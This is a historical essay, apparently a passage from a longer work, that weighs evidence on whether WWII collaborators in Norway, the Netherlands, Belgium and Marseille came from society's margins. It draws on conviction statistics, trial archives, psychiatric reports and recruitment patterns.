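Among those sentenced, 7.9 per cent of the men and 1.3 per cent of the women had an earlier conviction for a crime in Norway. Among people punished for ordinary crimes between 1946 and 1952, the figures were 44.7 and 30.2 per cent. Norwegian collaborators were evidently not drawn from the criminal population, but this is an easy test to pass, because almost any group of citizens would have fewer convictions than a group of criminals.

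The bureau had no figure for Norwegians in general, so the nearest substitute is the 1959 estimate for Danish men. The Norwegian collaborators' rate was lower in the towns (10.4 per cent against at least 12) and higher in the countryside (6.1 per cent against at most 4). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the collaborators had about as many convictions as other men. However, the figures come from different countries and are more than a decade apart, and the two countries may not have counted the same offences. The bureau also thought its forms had probably missed some earlier convictions, especially among people punished only for membership, which would make the true rate somewhat higher.

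The rate varied with what people had done. It was highest among those guilty of active collaboration, followed by the profiteers. It was also particularly high among male NS members who had profited from the occupation. It was fairly low among those convicted of both attacking the constitution and aiding the enemy. The bureau thought these were probably the party's leading figures, whom NS had screened more carefully. In Denmark, too, the rate depended on the kind of service.

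### East and west

The share of men found guilty varied widely by district. In Oslo the authorities found 46 of every 1,000 men above school age guilty, in the eastern inland county of Oppland 43, and in Hordaland on the west coast 10. The national figure was 28, so the representation ratio was 1.6 for Oslo men and 0.3 for Hordaland men. Party membership showed a similar regional pattern. At the start of 1945, NS had enrolled 2.6 per cent of the population in Oppland and 0.4 per cent in Sogn og Fjordane, another western county. Haakon Bingen, who compiled these figures for a government committee, warned that Oslo's percentage was probably too high because the party had moved many of its people to the capital.

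This regional pattern existed before the occupation. In the 1933 election, four eastern and southern counties, Akershus, Hedmark, Oppland and Telemark, gave NS 73 per cent of its rural votes. Karvonen, in *Ett storverk om europeisk fascism* (1982), a review of a large volume on the social roots of fascism, identifies the Oslo area and the eastern countryside, where big farmers dominated, as the two strongholds. Fascism gained little support in the west, which had a strong tradition of religious revival, a more equal society and some distance from the capital. Every county had poor people, drifters and failures, so a theory that relies only on them cannot explain why men in Oppland were four times as likely to be found guilty as men in Hordaland.

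The counties also allow a rough test of Christiansen's idea of group resistance. If disapproval keeps ordinary people out, a larger share of those who join where NS is weak should have a criminal past. The figures support this only partly. In the rural districts of Hordaland and Sogn og Fjordane, where NS was weak, 11 and 14 per cent of the sentenced men had an earlier conviction, compared with 3 and 5 per cent in those of Hedmark and Oppland, where it was strong. But NS was also weak in Møre og Romsdal and Nordland, where the figures were 4 and 3 per cent. The six rural districts with the fewest guilty men have an average of 7 per cent, against 5 per cent in the six with the most.

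Even this small difference may partly reflect the mix of cases in each county. Men sentenced only for membership made up half of Oppland's total and a fifth of Sogn og Fjordane's, so a larger share of the western group had done something worse than join. The Norwegian evidence supports Christiansen's theory only weakly.

### Recruitment as contagion

The Norwegian social scientist Stein Ugelvik Larsen treated the growth of NS as diffusion, like the spread of a rumour or a new farming method. In *The spread of nazism as a diffusion process* (1980), he compared mathematical models of diffusion with the party's recruitment by occupation and region between 1933 and 1945.

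Models of this kind usually contain two influences. One reaches everybody at once, as a broadcast or a change in the law does. The other passes from members to people they know. In a simple version:

new members = a × people not yet recruited + b × share already recruited × people not yet recruited

Here *a* is the strength of the outside influence and *b* the strength of personal contact. Suppose a district has 1,000 possible recruits. If only contact matters and *b* is 0.5, the party gains 45 people in the next period when it has 100 members, 125 when it has 500, and 45 when it has 900. Growth starts slowly, speeds up and then slows. If only the outside influence matters and *a* is 0.1, the gains are 90, 50 and 10, so growth is fastest at the start. The shape of the curve is therefore a clue to how people came to join.

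Outside circumstances appear to have driven recruitment nationally. The main NS organisation grew from 6,943 members in October 1940 to 23,797 by January 1941, an average gain of about 5,600 a month. The average monthly gain fell to about 890 in 1941, 560 in 1942 and 175 in 1943. Growth was fastest just after the Germans had made NS the only legal party, when membership suddenly offered influence, protection or a post. These are net figures, so they leave out new members who were offset by departures.

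The regional figures suggest that the party also spread from place to place. In January 1941 it had enrolled 1.5 per cent of the population in greater Oslo and 0.5 per cent in each of the northern counties of Nord-Trøndelag and Finnmark. Four years later the northern counties had almost caught up, at 2.1 and 2.3 per cent against 2.4 per cent in greater Oslo. Bergen and Hordaland had risen only from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. A late recruitment push from outside could have produced the same rise in the north, and county percentages cannot show who recruited whom. Tracing recruitment would require the names, addresses and joining dates of individual members.

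Contemporaries who knew the cases thought that personal surroundings mattered. The law professor Johannes Andenæs observed that support for NS often seemed to depend strongly on a person's social surroundings, and Bingen's studies suggested the same. The Berlin School of Economics describes local waves of people joining the German party too.

If this is right, it counts against the idea that members were isolated, because people without ties would be the last to join if membership spread through the influence of brothers, employers and neighbours. A narrower version of Sartre's view could still be true, since a family or a group of friends can be close-knit and still stand apart from the rest of the village. Testing this would require information on members' ties to people outside the party before they joined, which the treason statistics do not contain.

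### The missing occupations

Statistisk Sentralbyrå left occupation, education, income and family background off its form because prosecutors were already overworked and the bureau expected the answers to be hard to get and unreliable. NS had compiled figures on its members' occupations, but the bureau warned against using them to find out which occupations the party had recruited from. The figures showed members' jobs in November 1944, and a great many members had probably changed jobs since joining.

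Such changes could distort the result in either direction. A junior clerk whom the party had made head of an office would appear in 1944 as a senior official, which would make NS recruits look more respectable than they had been when they joined. A shopkeeper whose customers had deserted him might appear as a labourer, which would make recruits look lower in social standing than they had been.

The order in which people joined is less affected by this problem, provided the researcher uses each person's occupation at the time of joining. Djursaa, who compared the social backgrounds of Danish and Norwegian Nazis, noted that in Norway, too, people of higher status had joined before those of lower status. NS had fewer than 7,000 members in October 1940, and over 60,000 people had passed through it by the end, so the early members were a small minority. The later members may still have been quite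 ordinary, since the average status of a party that begins with lawyers, officers and large farmers will fall as its membership becomes more like the general population.

Peter Merkl, who summed up the findings for the whole of Europe in the volume that Karvonen reviewed, took a different view of the founders. He thought that the first individuals to take up fascist ideas, before there was any organisation, were usually the most deviant, both mentally and socially. Merkl's claim and the Norwegian finding can both be true, since a well-paid officer can still be an eccentric. Merkl also complained that studies of fascist parties very often lacked the occupation of the member's father, which is necessary to test for downward mobility. The Norwegian treason statistics lack it too.

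### Outcasts by law

By 1946 NS members were on the margins of Norwegian society because their fellow citizens had put them there. Under the decree of January 1942, a convicted member would lose the right to vote, serve in the armed forces, practise any licensed trade or profession, or hold a leading post in a company or association. The exile government's justice ministry thought this might hurt as much as three years in prison. The decree of December 1944 also allowed the courts to take away the right to own land, registered ships and company shares. The government had considered expelling collaborators from the country.

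Seemann shows that the government greatly reduced the scope of the penalty in August 1945, before the trials were fully under way, because excluding so many people threatened both reconciliation and the economy. The courts imposed the full loss of "public trust" on only 48 people, but 96 per cent of those sentenced lost at least some rights. For 7,782 of them, two-thirds of whom were women, the loss of rights was the only punishment. Parliament later restored political rights from 8 May 1950 to everyone whose prison sentence had been no longer than a year. The exclusion also affected families, and in 2023 the historian Lars-Erik Vaale completed a government-commissioned study of how the authorities had treated members' children, *Myndighetene og NS-barnene i Norge etter 1945*.

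Evidence gathered after the liberation can therefore mislead. A member who was out of work, friendless and barred from his profession in 1947 may have been respected when he joined in 1940.

Norwegian psychiatrists began looking for the causes of treason in these years. Ørnulv Ødegård studied mental disorder among NS supporters, and Harald Frøshaug studied young men who had fought for Germany. Olaug Bassøe examined 50 female collaborators, about 0.3 per cent of the 17,179 women whom the authorities found guilty, so her results could represent the rest only if she had chosen her subjects at random. Augusta Rasmussen tested the intelligence of 310 women who had associated with German soldiers, known by the insulting name *tyskertøser*. A relationship with a soldier differed from joining a party, so her results have little bearing on collaborationists.

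Giæver (2004), in *The Psychiatry of Quislingism*, finds the methods of the psychiatrists' project puzzlingly shallow. He considers whether better methods were unavailable at the time, but gives considerable weight to the general ostracism of collaborators, which shaped the psychiatrists' attitude to their subjects. Social research also made little progress. Bingen gathered information on 7,400 prisoners in December 1945, but his study remained unpublished, and the government committee he worked for dropped its plans for further studies because the results would have been too unreliable. Although Norway had counted its collaborators more completely than Denmark, in 1954 it still had no large study of their prewar lives comparable to Christiansen's.

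## The Netherlands and Belgium: what the special courts' files show

After the liberation the Dutch authorities investigated about 425,000 people for collaborating with the Germans, in a country of some nine million. Their files contain much that the Danish and Norwegian statistics lack, including letters from neighbours and statements by relatives. Two of the most detailed studies of Dutch collaborators each used about fifty cases, but their findings differ sharply. Jaap Hofman, who read psychiatric reports for a dissertation published in 1981, found men and women with little willpower or courage. Damsma and Schumacher, in *De strijd om Amsterdam* (2009), read the files of ordinary members of the NSB, the Dutch National Socialist movement, and found that they were often on good terms with neighbours who detested their politics.

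### A file on every suspect

The files make up the Central Archive for Special Jurisdiction (CABR, from its Dutch initials). According to Dutch Genealogy's *Source*, a guide for family historians, about 200 local services made the first inquiries and passed serious cases to a regional prosecutor, the procurator-fiscal. Special courts tried the most serious cases, and tribunals tried the lesser ones.

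Most people in the archive were never convicted. NL Times' *Files on 300,000 suspected WWII collaborators to be published in 2025* (2023), which uses an older total of 300,000 suspects, reports that the courts convicted about 20 per cent of them and sentenced 1,900 people to ten years or more. That makes about 60,000 convictions, or 14 per cent of the 425,000 people in the archive. The archive therefore records whom the Dutch suspected in 1945. The courts sentenced very few people to death, and the state executed 39 men and one woman.

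Whether a businessman became a suspect depended on fine distinctions. The Dutch authorities held that building airfields and coastal defences for the Germans was forbidden collaboration, but building stations and roads for the German army was not. One contractor could therefore become a suspect while another with the same politics and wealth did not. Ordinary party members usually spent time in detention but received no heavy punishment for membership alone.

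A typical file contains incriminating documents, letters, and statements by the suspect and by people who knew him. Some of it dates from before the liberation, when people were already collecting evidence for future trials. The files that Damsma and Schumacher used include signed vows of loyalty to the party, membership forms, and permits to keep a radio or a bicycle when other people had to hand theirs in. The whole archive will come to about 30 million scans, an average of about 70 per suspect.

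The scanning began in September 2023. *The War in Court Consortium*, a page by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war, Holocaust and genocide studies, gives a target of 152,000 scans a week and an end date of late 2027. Artificial intelligence will then make the text searchable. The National Archives planned to put the first files online in January 2025, but the Dutch privacy regulator issued a formal warning and the responsible minister, Eppo Bruins, stopped the release. His decree of 19 December 2024 extended the restrictions on the entire archive to 1 January 2026 (Staatscourant, the official gazette, 2024).

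On 2 January 2025 the archive published only an index of dead suspects' names, birth dates and birthplaces. NIOD (2025) called this "worrying and highly undesirable", since anyone could now find a grandfather's name online but not the accusation against him. Readers still had to go to The Hague to see a file, and only relatives and people with a demonstrable personal interest could make an appointment, according to Dutch News' *New legislation will open WWII collaboration archive* (2025). The minister then promised a law to open the archive.

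Staff are scanning the files court by court, according to the Huygens Institute, another partner in the project. They started with the special supreme court, the special courts and the tribunals, and planned to scan about 8 million pages by January 2025. A historian who sampled those early scans would therefore get people whose cases had reached a judge, and would miss most of the suspects whom prosecutors had let go.

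### How misfortune got into the files

Dutch writers had a clear picture of the collaborator before anybody had studied the files. De Haan and Romijn, in *Nieuwe geschiedschrijving van de collaboratie*, trace it to Theun de Vries's novel *W.A.-man* (1944), about a member of the party's uniformed fighting force. This picture showed him as a frustrated petty bourgeois who took out his resentment on his fellow citizens and seized the opportunities the Nazis offered to people who had lost social status. In the 1940s and 1950s, historians borrowed the vocabulary of the trials, which emphasized psychological defects such as lack of conscience, a craving for importance and sadism. These terms came from ordinary criminal law and suited the very worst cases.

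De Haan and Romijn think that describing a collaborator as an individual medical case allowed Dutch society to treat him and take him back without having to discuss the politics he had shared with thousands of others.

People who defended collaborators also encouraged the view that they were misfits. The historian Helen Grevers studied letters that relatives, friends and neighbours sent to the police and the courts on behalf of the accused. The writers avoided political arguments and pleaded poor schooling, hard times, limited intelligence or the need to reunite a family. Because they were trying to get the accused home, their letters are better evidence that the accused had people willing to help them than that they were misfits.

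### Fifty-two psychiatric reports

Hofman's *De collaborateur* is a social-psychological study of people who committed crimes in the service of the occupier. He used 52 psychiatric reports written for their trials. The subjects were manhunters, murderers, men who had beaten prisoners, soldiers, informers, police officials and women.

Hofman was looking for something collaborators had in common, and reviewed the theories then available. Sartre and the Dutch psychiatrists Baan and Rümke had proposed weak social integration, an immature personality, or a passive love of the victor as explanations. The philosopher Theodor Adorno and his colleagues had devised the F-scale, a questionnaire meant to measure how receptive a person is to fascism. Hofman's cases confirmed none of these ideas, and he concluded that one collaborator is not like another.

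All of his subjects did seem to lack qualities that keep a life on course, such as willpower, a capacity to integrate and a fair amount of courage. He thought this weakness mattered much more than sadism or lust for power. In his view, weak people had joined strictly hierarchical organisations, been unable to resist their demands, and behaved worse and worse. He concluded that in normal times nobody would have singled them out as likely to commit serious crimes.

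That conclusion is a problem for the marginality thesis, because Hofman's cases should have supported it better than almost any others. Dutch courts had little regard for psychiatry and asked for few reports, mostly, it seems, on defendants who might face the death penalty. The 52 people in his study were less than 0.1 per cent of those convicted, and they were among the more violent offenders, unlike Mortensson's random sample of Danish prisoners.

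The finding about willpower is less reliable, because the psychiatrists knew what their subjects had done and the reports cover only those subjects. Many people who never harmed anyone would also have seemed weak-willed under orders from a Nazi police chief.

Collaborators were in any case unlikely to share a character, because the law treated so many different acts as collaboration. "Aid to the enemy" could mean manufacturing weapons or, for a local baker, delivering cakes. Those who enlisted with the Germans included convinced Nazis and boys who could no longer bear to live with their parents.

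### Forty-five Nazis in Amsterdam

Between 1968 and 1975, the historians Loe de Jong and A. A. de Jonge established a different account, in which most people who joined the NSB after the German invasion were job-hunters, and membership cut them off from the rest of the population. To test this account, Damsma and Schumacher read 45 files on Amsterdam members, along with diaries, memoirs, police records, the party's reports on its own members and its local paper, *De Daad*.

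Party members kept their radios and bicycles, often received extra food coupons and could get posts in local government, and some took Jewish property. But the party also expected a good deal of them. In 1944 the Amsterdam district held 543 closed meetings, 165 social evenings and 66 public meetings. Of the 45 people in the files, at least 25 wore the party badge and at least 26 a uniform, in a city where opponents smashed members' windows every week. Two-thirds sold the party weekly or collected dues. By the spring of 1944, more than a year after the German defeat at Stalingrad, a careful opportunist would have been looking for a way out, yet that was when sales of the weekly peaked.

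One such opportunist, a shoemaker described in his son's memoirs, joined because a cautious link with the pro-German side might turn out to be useful. He refused to march or attend meetings that were not about shoemaking, and he resigned after a few months of pressure from his group leader. If the party regularly drove out people like him, the members who stayed would be more committed, on average, than all those who had joined.

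The evidence on isolation is more directly relevant to Sartre. A housekeeper joined the NSB after working for the same family for forty years. The family opposed the party, but their relationship with her did not change. A women's choir kept its Nazi conductor. A Protestant minister named Ekering recruited for the party and gave the Hitler salute after a wedding, yet a man in the resistance later thanked Ekering's wife for her hospitality during the occupation. The man had told his parents to ask Ekering for help if the Germans arrested him.

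These ties are evidence against the idea that members had been badly integrated, because most of the ties must have existed before the person joined. The NSB also had a social life of its own, with knitting groups, boat trips, a weekly swimming hour and, in the cold winter of 1941–42, a heated house for members who could not afford fuel. Damsma and Schumacher compare this to the rest of Dutch society, in which Catholics, Protestants and socialists each had their own clubs, unions and newspapers. Sartre would have seen it as what a lonely person wants from a movement. Friendships inside the party fit both views, so only friendships outside it can help to decide between them.

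We cannot tell from forty-five files how common such friendships were. Amsterdam had about 10,000 members, and even if the sample had been random, a figure like 25 out of 45 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Prosecutors also kept evidence of uniforms and flags because it was incriminating, so the files on active members are probably fuller. Grevers found that about 30 per cent of collaborators received at least one letter of support from someone outside the party, although some of the others may never have asked for one.

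There are also signs of isolation. NIOD's *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)* records that around 65,000 people from collaborators' families fled to Germany in September 1944, when a rumour spread that the Allies were hours away. They evidently expected hostility from some of their neighbours. Damsma and Schumacher also describe an eighteen-year-old whose diary mentions almost nobody outside the movement.

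The date of joining is harder to interpret in the Netherlands than in Denmark or Norway. The Dutch government had banned civil servants from the NSB in 1933, and in 1936 the Catholic Church denied the sacraments to members. Civil servants and Catholics therefore had strong reasons not to join before the Germans came. Older members despised the newcomers of 1940 as *meikevers* (cockchafers, beetles that appear in May). But the files show that many of these newcomers had sympathised with the party for years, and some had worked for it in secret. The ban had kept out well-integrated sympathisers in particular, so prewar membership lists would make Dutch Nazism look more marginal than it was.

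### One man, two descriptions

Sampling explains much of the difference between Hofman's results and those of Damsma and Schumacher. Hofman studied people on trial for grave crimes, while Damsma and Schumacher studied the rank and file of a party with about 10,000 members in one city. They also measured different things. Hofman's psychiatrists assessed character, whereas Damsma and Schumacher looked at conduct and relationships, and a person can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

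An Amsterdam factory worker in Damsma and Schumacher's sample was the only NSB member at his workplace and in his family. His workmates sent him notes promising to hang him and threw a piece of iron at his head, and he often sat crying in the manager's office. His relatives, some of whom were hiding people from the Germans, went on seeing him as before. He betrayed the workmates who tormented him, but not the Jews in his brother-in-law's house. His case shows how easily the choice of informant can affect how a collaborator is judged. A psychiatrist who interviewed the manager before examining him might have reported an unstable outcast, while a historian who began with the brother-in-law would have found a trusted member of the family.

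His party membership led to his isolation at the factory, which then helped turn him into an informer. His case also differs in this way from the marginality thesis, which assumes that people were isolated before they joined.

Damsma's *Nazis in the Netherlands* (2013) continued this line of work with a social history of Dutch collaborators between 1940 and 1945. The CABR could support a much larger test. The published index gives a date and place of birth for every suspect it lists, so a researcher with access to the files could draw several thousand names at random and compare their occupations and families with those of other people born in the same town and year.

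### The Gestapo's helpers in Antwerp

Some Belgians went much further than joining a party. The German security police in Antwerp, which included the Gestapo, depended on local staff. One German officer there counted nine Germans and forty Flemings. The Flemish interpreters also recruited informants, questioned prisoners and took part in round-ups.

Van Eetvelde's *De weg van Vlaamse ‘daders’ naar de Gestapo* (2009) uses the files of the Belgian military courts because the Germans burned most of their own papers when they left. He established the age, schooling and occupation of 40 Flemish helpers and reconstructed the lives of 24 in detail. He warns that the courts concentrated on a few notorious figures and that helpers who had died or vanished could not give their side.

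His study includes the father's occupation, which Merkl found lacking in most research on fascist parties. The fathers were clerks, teachers, self-employed men and, strikingly often, professional soldiers or policemen. The sons had a lower social position than their fathers, and many had been small traders or self-employed just before the occupation. This is the most direct evidence so far that some collaborators were déclassé, but it needs a comparison with other Antwerp men of the same age, since the depression and the war hurt small traders in general. The helpers were also reasonably educated, and had often spent longer at school than the Germans who gave them orders.

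Van Eetvelde compares them with two other groups. Lieven Saerens studied the "Jew hunters", members of the Flemish SS whom the security police used to track down Jews in hiding in Antwerp. Ad van Liempt studied the Henneicke Column, Dutchmen who arrested Jews in 1943 for a payment per head.

| | Antwerp interpreters | Antwerp "Jew hunters" | Henneicke Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Somewhat older than Flemish soldiers in German service | About 27 | Almost 40 on average |
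| Schooling | Mostly primary, some secondary or technical | Mixed; a fair number had higher education, mainly in the arts | Lowest of the three groups |
| Usual work | Traders, self-employed | Junior clerks | Salesmen, commercial travellers, office clerks |
| Main motive, according to the historian | Psychological, often to make up for a failed life | Psychological, a sense of grievance | Money |

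The two groups of hunters did much the same work but had different backgrounds. The Germans recruited the Antwerp hunters from a political organisation and attracted the Dutch ones with a bounty. The Dutch hunters Van Liempt studied had typically drifted from job to job, and he calls them schlemiels, men who had failed in society. Danish party members and guards differed in a similar way. Collaborators' backgrounds appear to have depended at least as much on how the Germans recruited them as on the crimes they went on to commit.

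Van Eetvelde sorts the interpreters into four types: opportunists, ideological perpetrators, "traditional" collaborators from Flemish nationalist movements, and resisters who changed sides. Emiel Thonon, one of the opportunists, fits the marginality thesis almost perfectly. His mother abandoned him and his father was unknown. The police rejected his application, his first wife and their child died in childbirth, and in 1928 a court sentenced him to six months for assault. His second wife died in January 1941, and he lost his livelihood. The Flemish SS rejected him because, as an illegitimate child, he could not prove "Aryan" descent, so he would not appear in SS personnel files. He became a night watchman and black-market dealer, informed on a resistance group he had met through his trade, and received a job with the Gestapo as a reward.

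Willy Vandevelde, one of the traditional collaborators, had a much more orderly early life. He stayed at school until he was eighteen, wrote a play full of Flemish nationalist slogans and joined the nationalist party VNV after the occupation began. He worked in an office that recruited labour for Germany, then enlisted in the Waffen-SS, which moved him to the Antwerp security police because he spoke German. A secretary there said he enjoyed seeing people suffer. His fiancée left him soon after he took the job, so he, too, lost a close tie only after he had begun collaborating.

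Background explains least about the resisters who changed sides. Before their arrests, neither Eugeen Dirckx nor Ans van Dijk would have stood out as a misfit likely to collaborate. Dirckx, a student and fierce anti-communist, was working for the resistance when the Germans arrested him in May 1943. When he learned that his group was communist, he gave the Germans its membership lists. They then offered him a choice between a concentration camp and a job. Van Dijk, the only woman executed in the Netherlands for collaboration, was a Jew who began betraying other Jews in hiding after the German security service arrested her.

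Many of the interpreters described their own lives as failures, and Van Eetvelde takes this seriously as a motive. He also notes that after the war they cited private troubles and financial losses to justify what they had done. Unlike deaths, bankruptcies and convictions, a sense of failure cannot be checked.

### Two official theories of treason

The Belgian authorities began the purge by interning up to 40,000 suspects between 1944 and 1946, according to Belspo's *De internering van collaboratieverdachten in België (1944-1946)*. In *Onverwerkt verleden*, the standard account of the trials, Dhondt and Huyse (1991) calculate that the military courts had judged about 10,000 collaborators by the end of September 1945, a fifth of their eventual total. From January 1946 to May 1947 the courts averaged about 1,700 judgments a month, with peaks of 2,700 in May and June 1946. At that speed, few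 defendants can have received the kind of biographical inquiry that Van Eetvelde found in his most prominent cases.

Politics influenced Belgian trials more than Dutch ones. De Haan and Romijn, drawing on Huyse, explain that both collaboration and its punishment were tied to older conflicts in Belgian society. Many Flemish collaborators came from families that the state had already accused of disloyalty in the First World War, when some Flemish nationalists had worked with the Germans. After 1945 the state took away their political rights, and they remained a bitter but close-knit group. They had strong ties to family and movement but weak ties to the state, as did Denmark's German minority.

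The Dutch and Belgian governments also tried to reform collaborators in different ways, as Grevers shows in *De opsluiting van collaborateurs in België en Nederland, 1946-1950* and in a book on the same subject. According to Lyngholm and Lundtofte's summary of her comparison, Dutch officials concluded that collaborators had acted mainly from economic and social motives, and treated them accordingly, while Belgian officials, in a nationally divided country, made prisoners learn to love their nation and state.

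Each theory probably influenced what officials wrote down. An official who blamed collaboration on hardship would ask a prisoner about jobs, debts and childhood, while one who blamed it on disloyalty would ask about flags, songs and party meetings. Two men with identical lives could then leave a Dutch file about unemployment and a Belgian file about Flemish nationalism. A historian who compared the files without allowing for this would conclude that Dutch collaborators were social misfits and that Belgian collaborators acted from conviction.

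The effect has limits, since Thonon's Belgian file is full of private misfortune and the Dutch files contain plenty of political conviction. Grevers also compared how the two countries treated prisoners, which is only indirect evidence of how their police questioned suspects in 1945.

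## Marseille: trial files that fit the marginality thesis best

Among historians who have worked through collaborators' trial files, Jankowski comes closest to agreeing with the marginality thesis. He concluded that collaborators often came from the margins of society and that resisters rarely did. His 1989 book, *Communism and Collaboration*, follows Simon Sabiani, a neighbourhood political boss who led the PPF in Marseille, and the people who went with him into German service. Cobb (1989), reviewing the book in *Loyalty to Simon*, reports that it draws on some hundreds of postwar trials and on interviews with survivors, including Sabiani's daughter and his former chauffeur. In a 1991 article, Jankowski compared similar trial files with the records that the Vichy police had kept on the resisters they arrested.

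The police records let him compare collaborators with resisters from the same region, a comparison group that the Danish and Norwegian statisticians lacked. But resisters may have been unusually well settled, so the comparison cannot show that collaborators were worse off than the majority, who joined neither side.

### A boss who found people jobs

Sabiani moved to Marseille from Corsica in 1907, lost an eye in the First World War and in 1922 became the first Communist to win elected office in the city. He left the party a year later but kept his following because he found people work. According to the New York Review of Books review of the book, he held court every day in a favourite bar, handing out jobs and favours. This exchange of favours for loyalty is called clientelism. In 1935 the left won the city hall, which ended Sabiani's supply of municipal jobs, and the next year he joined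 Doriot's new party, the PPF.

The PPF's prewar base in Marseille was identifiable by ethnicity, occupation and neighbourhood. Cobb lists municipal employees, firemen, dustmen, tram drivers and sailors in Sabiani's network, along with bar owners and gangsters, and assumes that a large share were Corsicans. Several former members said in the 1980s that they had joined to please Sabiani and cared nothing for the party. Many of these people were poor and some were criminals, but they were not isolated, because they had a neighbourhood, a circle of friends and a patron who looked after them.

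The book nevertheless ends by warning that "poorly integrated groups are unguided missiles" that will sooner or later find a leader. That description fits Sabiani's early followers only if integration means having a place in the wider society, because, like the Flemish nationalists, they had strong ties to one another but weak ties to national institutions.

After German troops occupied southern France in November 1942, Sabiani again had jobs to offer, now with the German navy and military intelligence. Jankowski describes a wave of young men entering the party, many of them workers or unemployed, who had nothing in common except the fear of forced labour in Germany. The new followers were less often Corsican or lower middle class than the old ones, and more often unemployed drifters. Many of the original members had probably left. The party's leader and city were the same, so its membership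 probably changed because of what it could now offer and who needed it.

### Why people joined

Jankowski estimates that possibly as many as a third of Marseille's *miliciens* joined to avoid the STO. The Milice was a paramilitary force that the Vichy government set up in January 1943 and used against the Resistance and Jews. About a quarter of the city's volunteers for the LVF, a French legion that fought the Soviet Union in German uniform, joined simply to get away from their lives. So did about a fifth of the volunteers for the French unit of the Waffen-SS. A third of the Organisation Todt's French employees in the city signed on for the work.

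Recruits who wanted to get away fit the marginality thesis best. One seventeen-year-old from a broken family had grown up in state homes and had just left prison after a black-market conviction when he joined the Waffen-SS "in a moment of despair". Cobb cites a sixteen-year-old ward of the state who lied about his age and never returned from the Eastern Front, and a man of 24 who worked occasionally in the shipyards and lived in squalor with mentally ill parents. These recruits had few ties to keep them at home. Another seventeen-year-old, who was afraid to go home because his employer had sacked him for stealing two packets of cigarettes, is weaker evidence for the thesis, since a boy from any family could get into such trouble.

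Needing a job is weaker evidence of marginality. Many of the Todt employees in Marseille were taxi drivers and chauffeurs whose trade had collapsed during the occupation. In Étampes, south of Paris, the police listed 91 local people who had worked for the Germans and noted nothing else unusual about them. They were 28 artisans, 24 unskilled workers (about a quarter of the total), 18 skilled workers, 16 service employees and five people in professional or managerial jobs. Most were employees rather than collaborationists.

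Fear of the STO is the weakest evidence of a person's place in society, because the draft threatened whole age groups. One man told investigators that he had joined the Milice because his widowed mother, wife, baby, sister and grand-nephew all lived on his earnings. A university student got into the PPF in the spring of 1944 because his parents were friends of its local leader. A Marseille policeman joined the Milice after hearing on the BBC that the Germans were going to deport a third of his colleagues. These men had families, friends or a profession, and they joined collaborationist organisations for protection.

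About three-quarters of the LVF volunteers and four-fifths of the Waffen-SS volunteers joined mainly for reasons other than escape. Jankowski still believes that desperate and marginal people far outnumbered idealists in both units, but the figures for escape alone are not enough to show that.

### Criminals in German service

Some collaborators had been criminals before the Germans arrived. In Paris, many of the rue Lauriston gang, which worked for the Gestapo, had convictions for theft, embezzlement, vagrancy or assaulting policemen. The people who hunted Jews and labour evaders in Marseille routinely blackmailed and robbed those they found. Cobb adds that former murderers and ex-convicts were among the people who owed Sabiani favours.

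Resisters broke the law too. The *maquis*, armed resisters who lived in the hills and forests, raided town halls for ration cards and stole food, clothing and tobacco. Jankowski argues that the maquis stole because they had to live in hiding, whereas the hunters treated collaboration as one more kind of crime. The distinction is reasonable, but his article gives no count of the hunters' convictions from before they joined.

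Some criminals turned to the Resistance before they worked for the Germans. In March 1943 a black marketeer from Marseille joined a maquis group in the Alps, then left it to form a gang of thieves. The maquis caught him twice, but he escaped both times. He later became a German agent and betrayed his former companions. The two best-known gangsters in Marseille also considered working for the Resistance but decided against it because the risks were high and the profits small. After the liberation, petty criminals sold forged Resistance identity cards for 5,000 to 10,000 francs each. A criminal past seems to have made people willing to work for whoever paid or protected them, which until the summer of 1944 usually meant the Germans.

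### Two ways out of the labour draft

The STO comes close to a natural experiment because it put many similar young men in the same difficulty at the same time. The men whom gendarmes found in the abandoned farmhouse in May 1943 had been complaining about the draft when a Resistance recruiter overheard them. He offered them a way out and sent them to a colleague in Sainte-Maxime, on the coast. The Marseille drifter whom a psychologist later judged weak and short-sighted spent his time in the dance halls of the rue Thubaneau. When officials came to one of these halls one night to take him for the STO, he hurriedly joined the PPF. Collaborationist recruiters also listened for complaints in cafés and sometimes rescued conscripts about to board the train to Germany.

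Jankowski accepts that chance could decide which recruiter a frightened man met, but he calls this explanation "a seductive half-truth" because he thinks chance explains the meeting and not its outcome. In his view, the two sides attracted different kinds of people. Resisters had at least a vague sense of a collective interest, while collaborators sought only their own immediate escape.

He bases this partly on what people did after joining. PPF members who had joined to avoid the STO took no interest in the party's ideas and tried to stay away from its meetings. Some prudently kept up their contacts in the Resistance, and one had his name removed from the party's lists. A former prostitute who had joined to keep her lover company said they had "PPF ideas" but did not say what these were. When pressed, she said she had wanted to eat with him in a restaurant connected with the party. By contrast,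 most of the men who reached the maquis adapted to harsh discipline and learned to fight.

The maquis also attracted only a small minority of the conscripts. In the Jura, about half fled and perhaps one in five of those joined the maquis, or about 10 per cent of all conscripts. In the Toulouse region, about a fifth fled and a quarter of those joined, or 5 per cent. Most evaders hid with friends or in the country, so those who chose the maquis probably wanted more than a hiding place.

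But the same reasoning applies to the PPF and the Milice, which most conscripts also avoided. Joining may also have caused a recruit's later behaviour. The maquis gave a young man comrades, leaders and training, while the PPF left many of its refugees alone. If the PPF had recruited the men from the farmhouse instead, they might have been the ones skipping party meetings. Jankowski writes that labour evaders *became* resisters in the maquis, and that some left after a short time. As in the Amsterdam NSB, those who stayed were probably more committed.

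A better test would compare people who had received offers from both sides, but people who turned a recruiter down seldom appear in the files. The nearest substitute is people who served both sides. According to The New York Review of Books, seven of the seventeen Sabiani followers tried for working with the German police had also been in the Resistance at some time. Some, but not all, had changed sides to save their lives.

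In 1940 Sabiani's son François was preparing to leave for London and join General de Gaulle when his father drove through the night to the Spanish border and brought him back. François later joined the LVF and died on the Russian front in June 1942. He clearly wanted to fight, and his father's intervention strongly influenced which side he fought for. For at least some people, chance and family can evidently matter more than the meeting with a recruiter.

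### How far the files can be trusted

Like the Danish defendants, the accused in Marseille had good reason to plead hunger or fear instead of conviction. In a note to the article, Jankowski writes that historians should use pretrial statements with caution, though the accounts are often plausible and witnesses often support them. But a witness who confirmed that the STO had summoned a man could not know whether he would otherwise have stayed out of the Milice.

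The interviews provide a partial check on the defendants' accounts. People who said in the 1980s that they had joined the PPF for Sabiani's sake no longer faced a judge, although they still had reputations to protect. Their account matches what some defendants had said at a time when, as Cobb notes, judges made allowances for personal loyalty.

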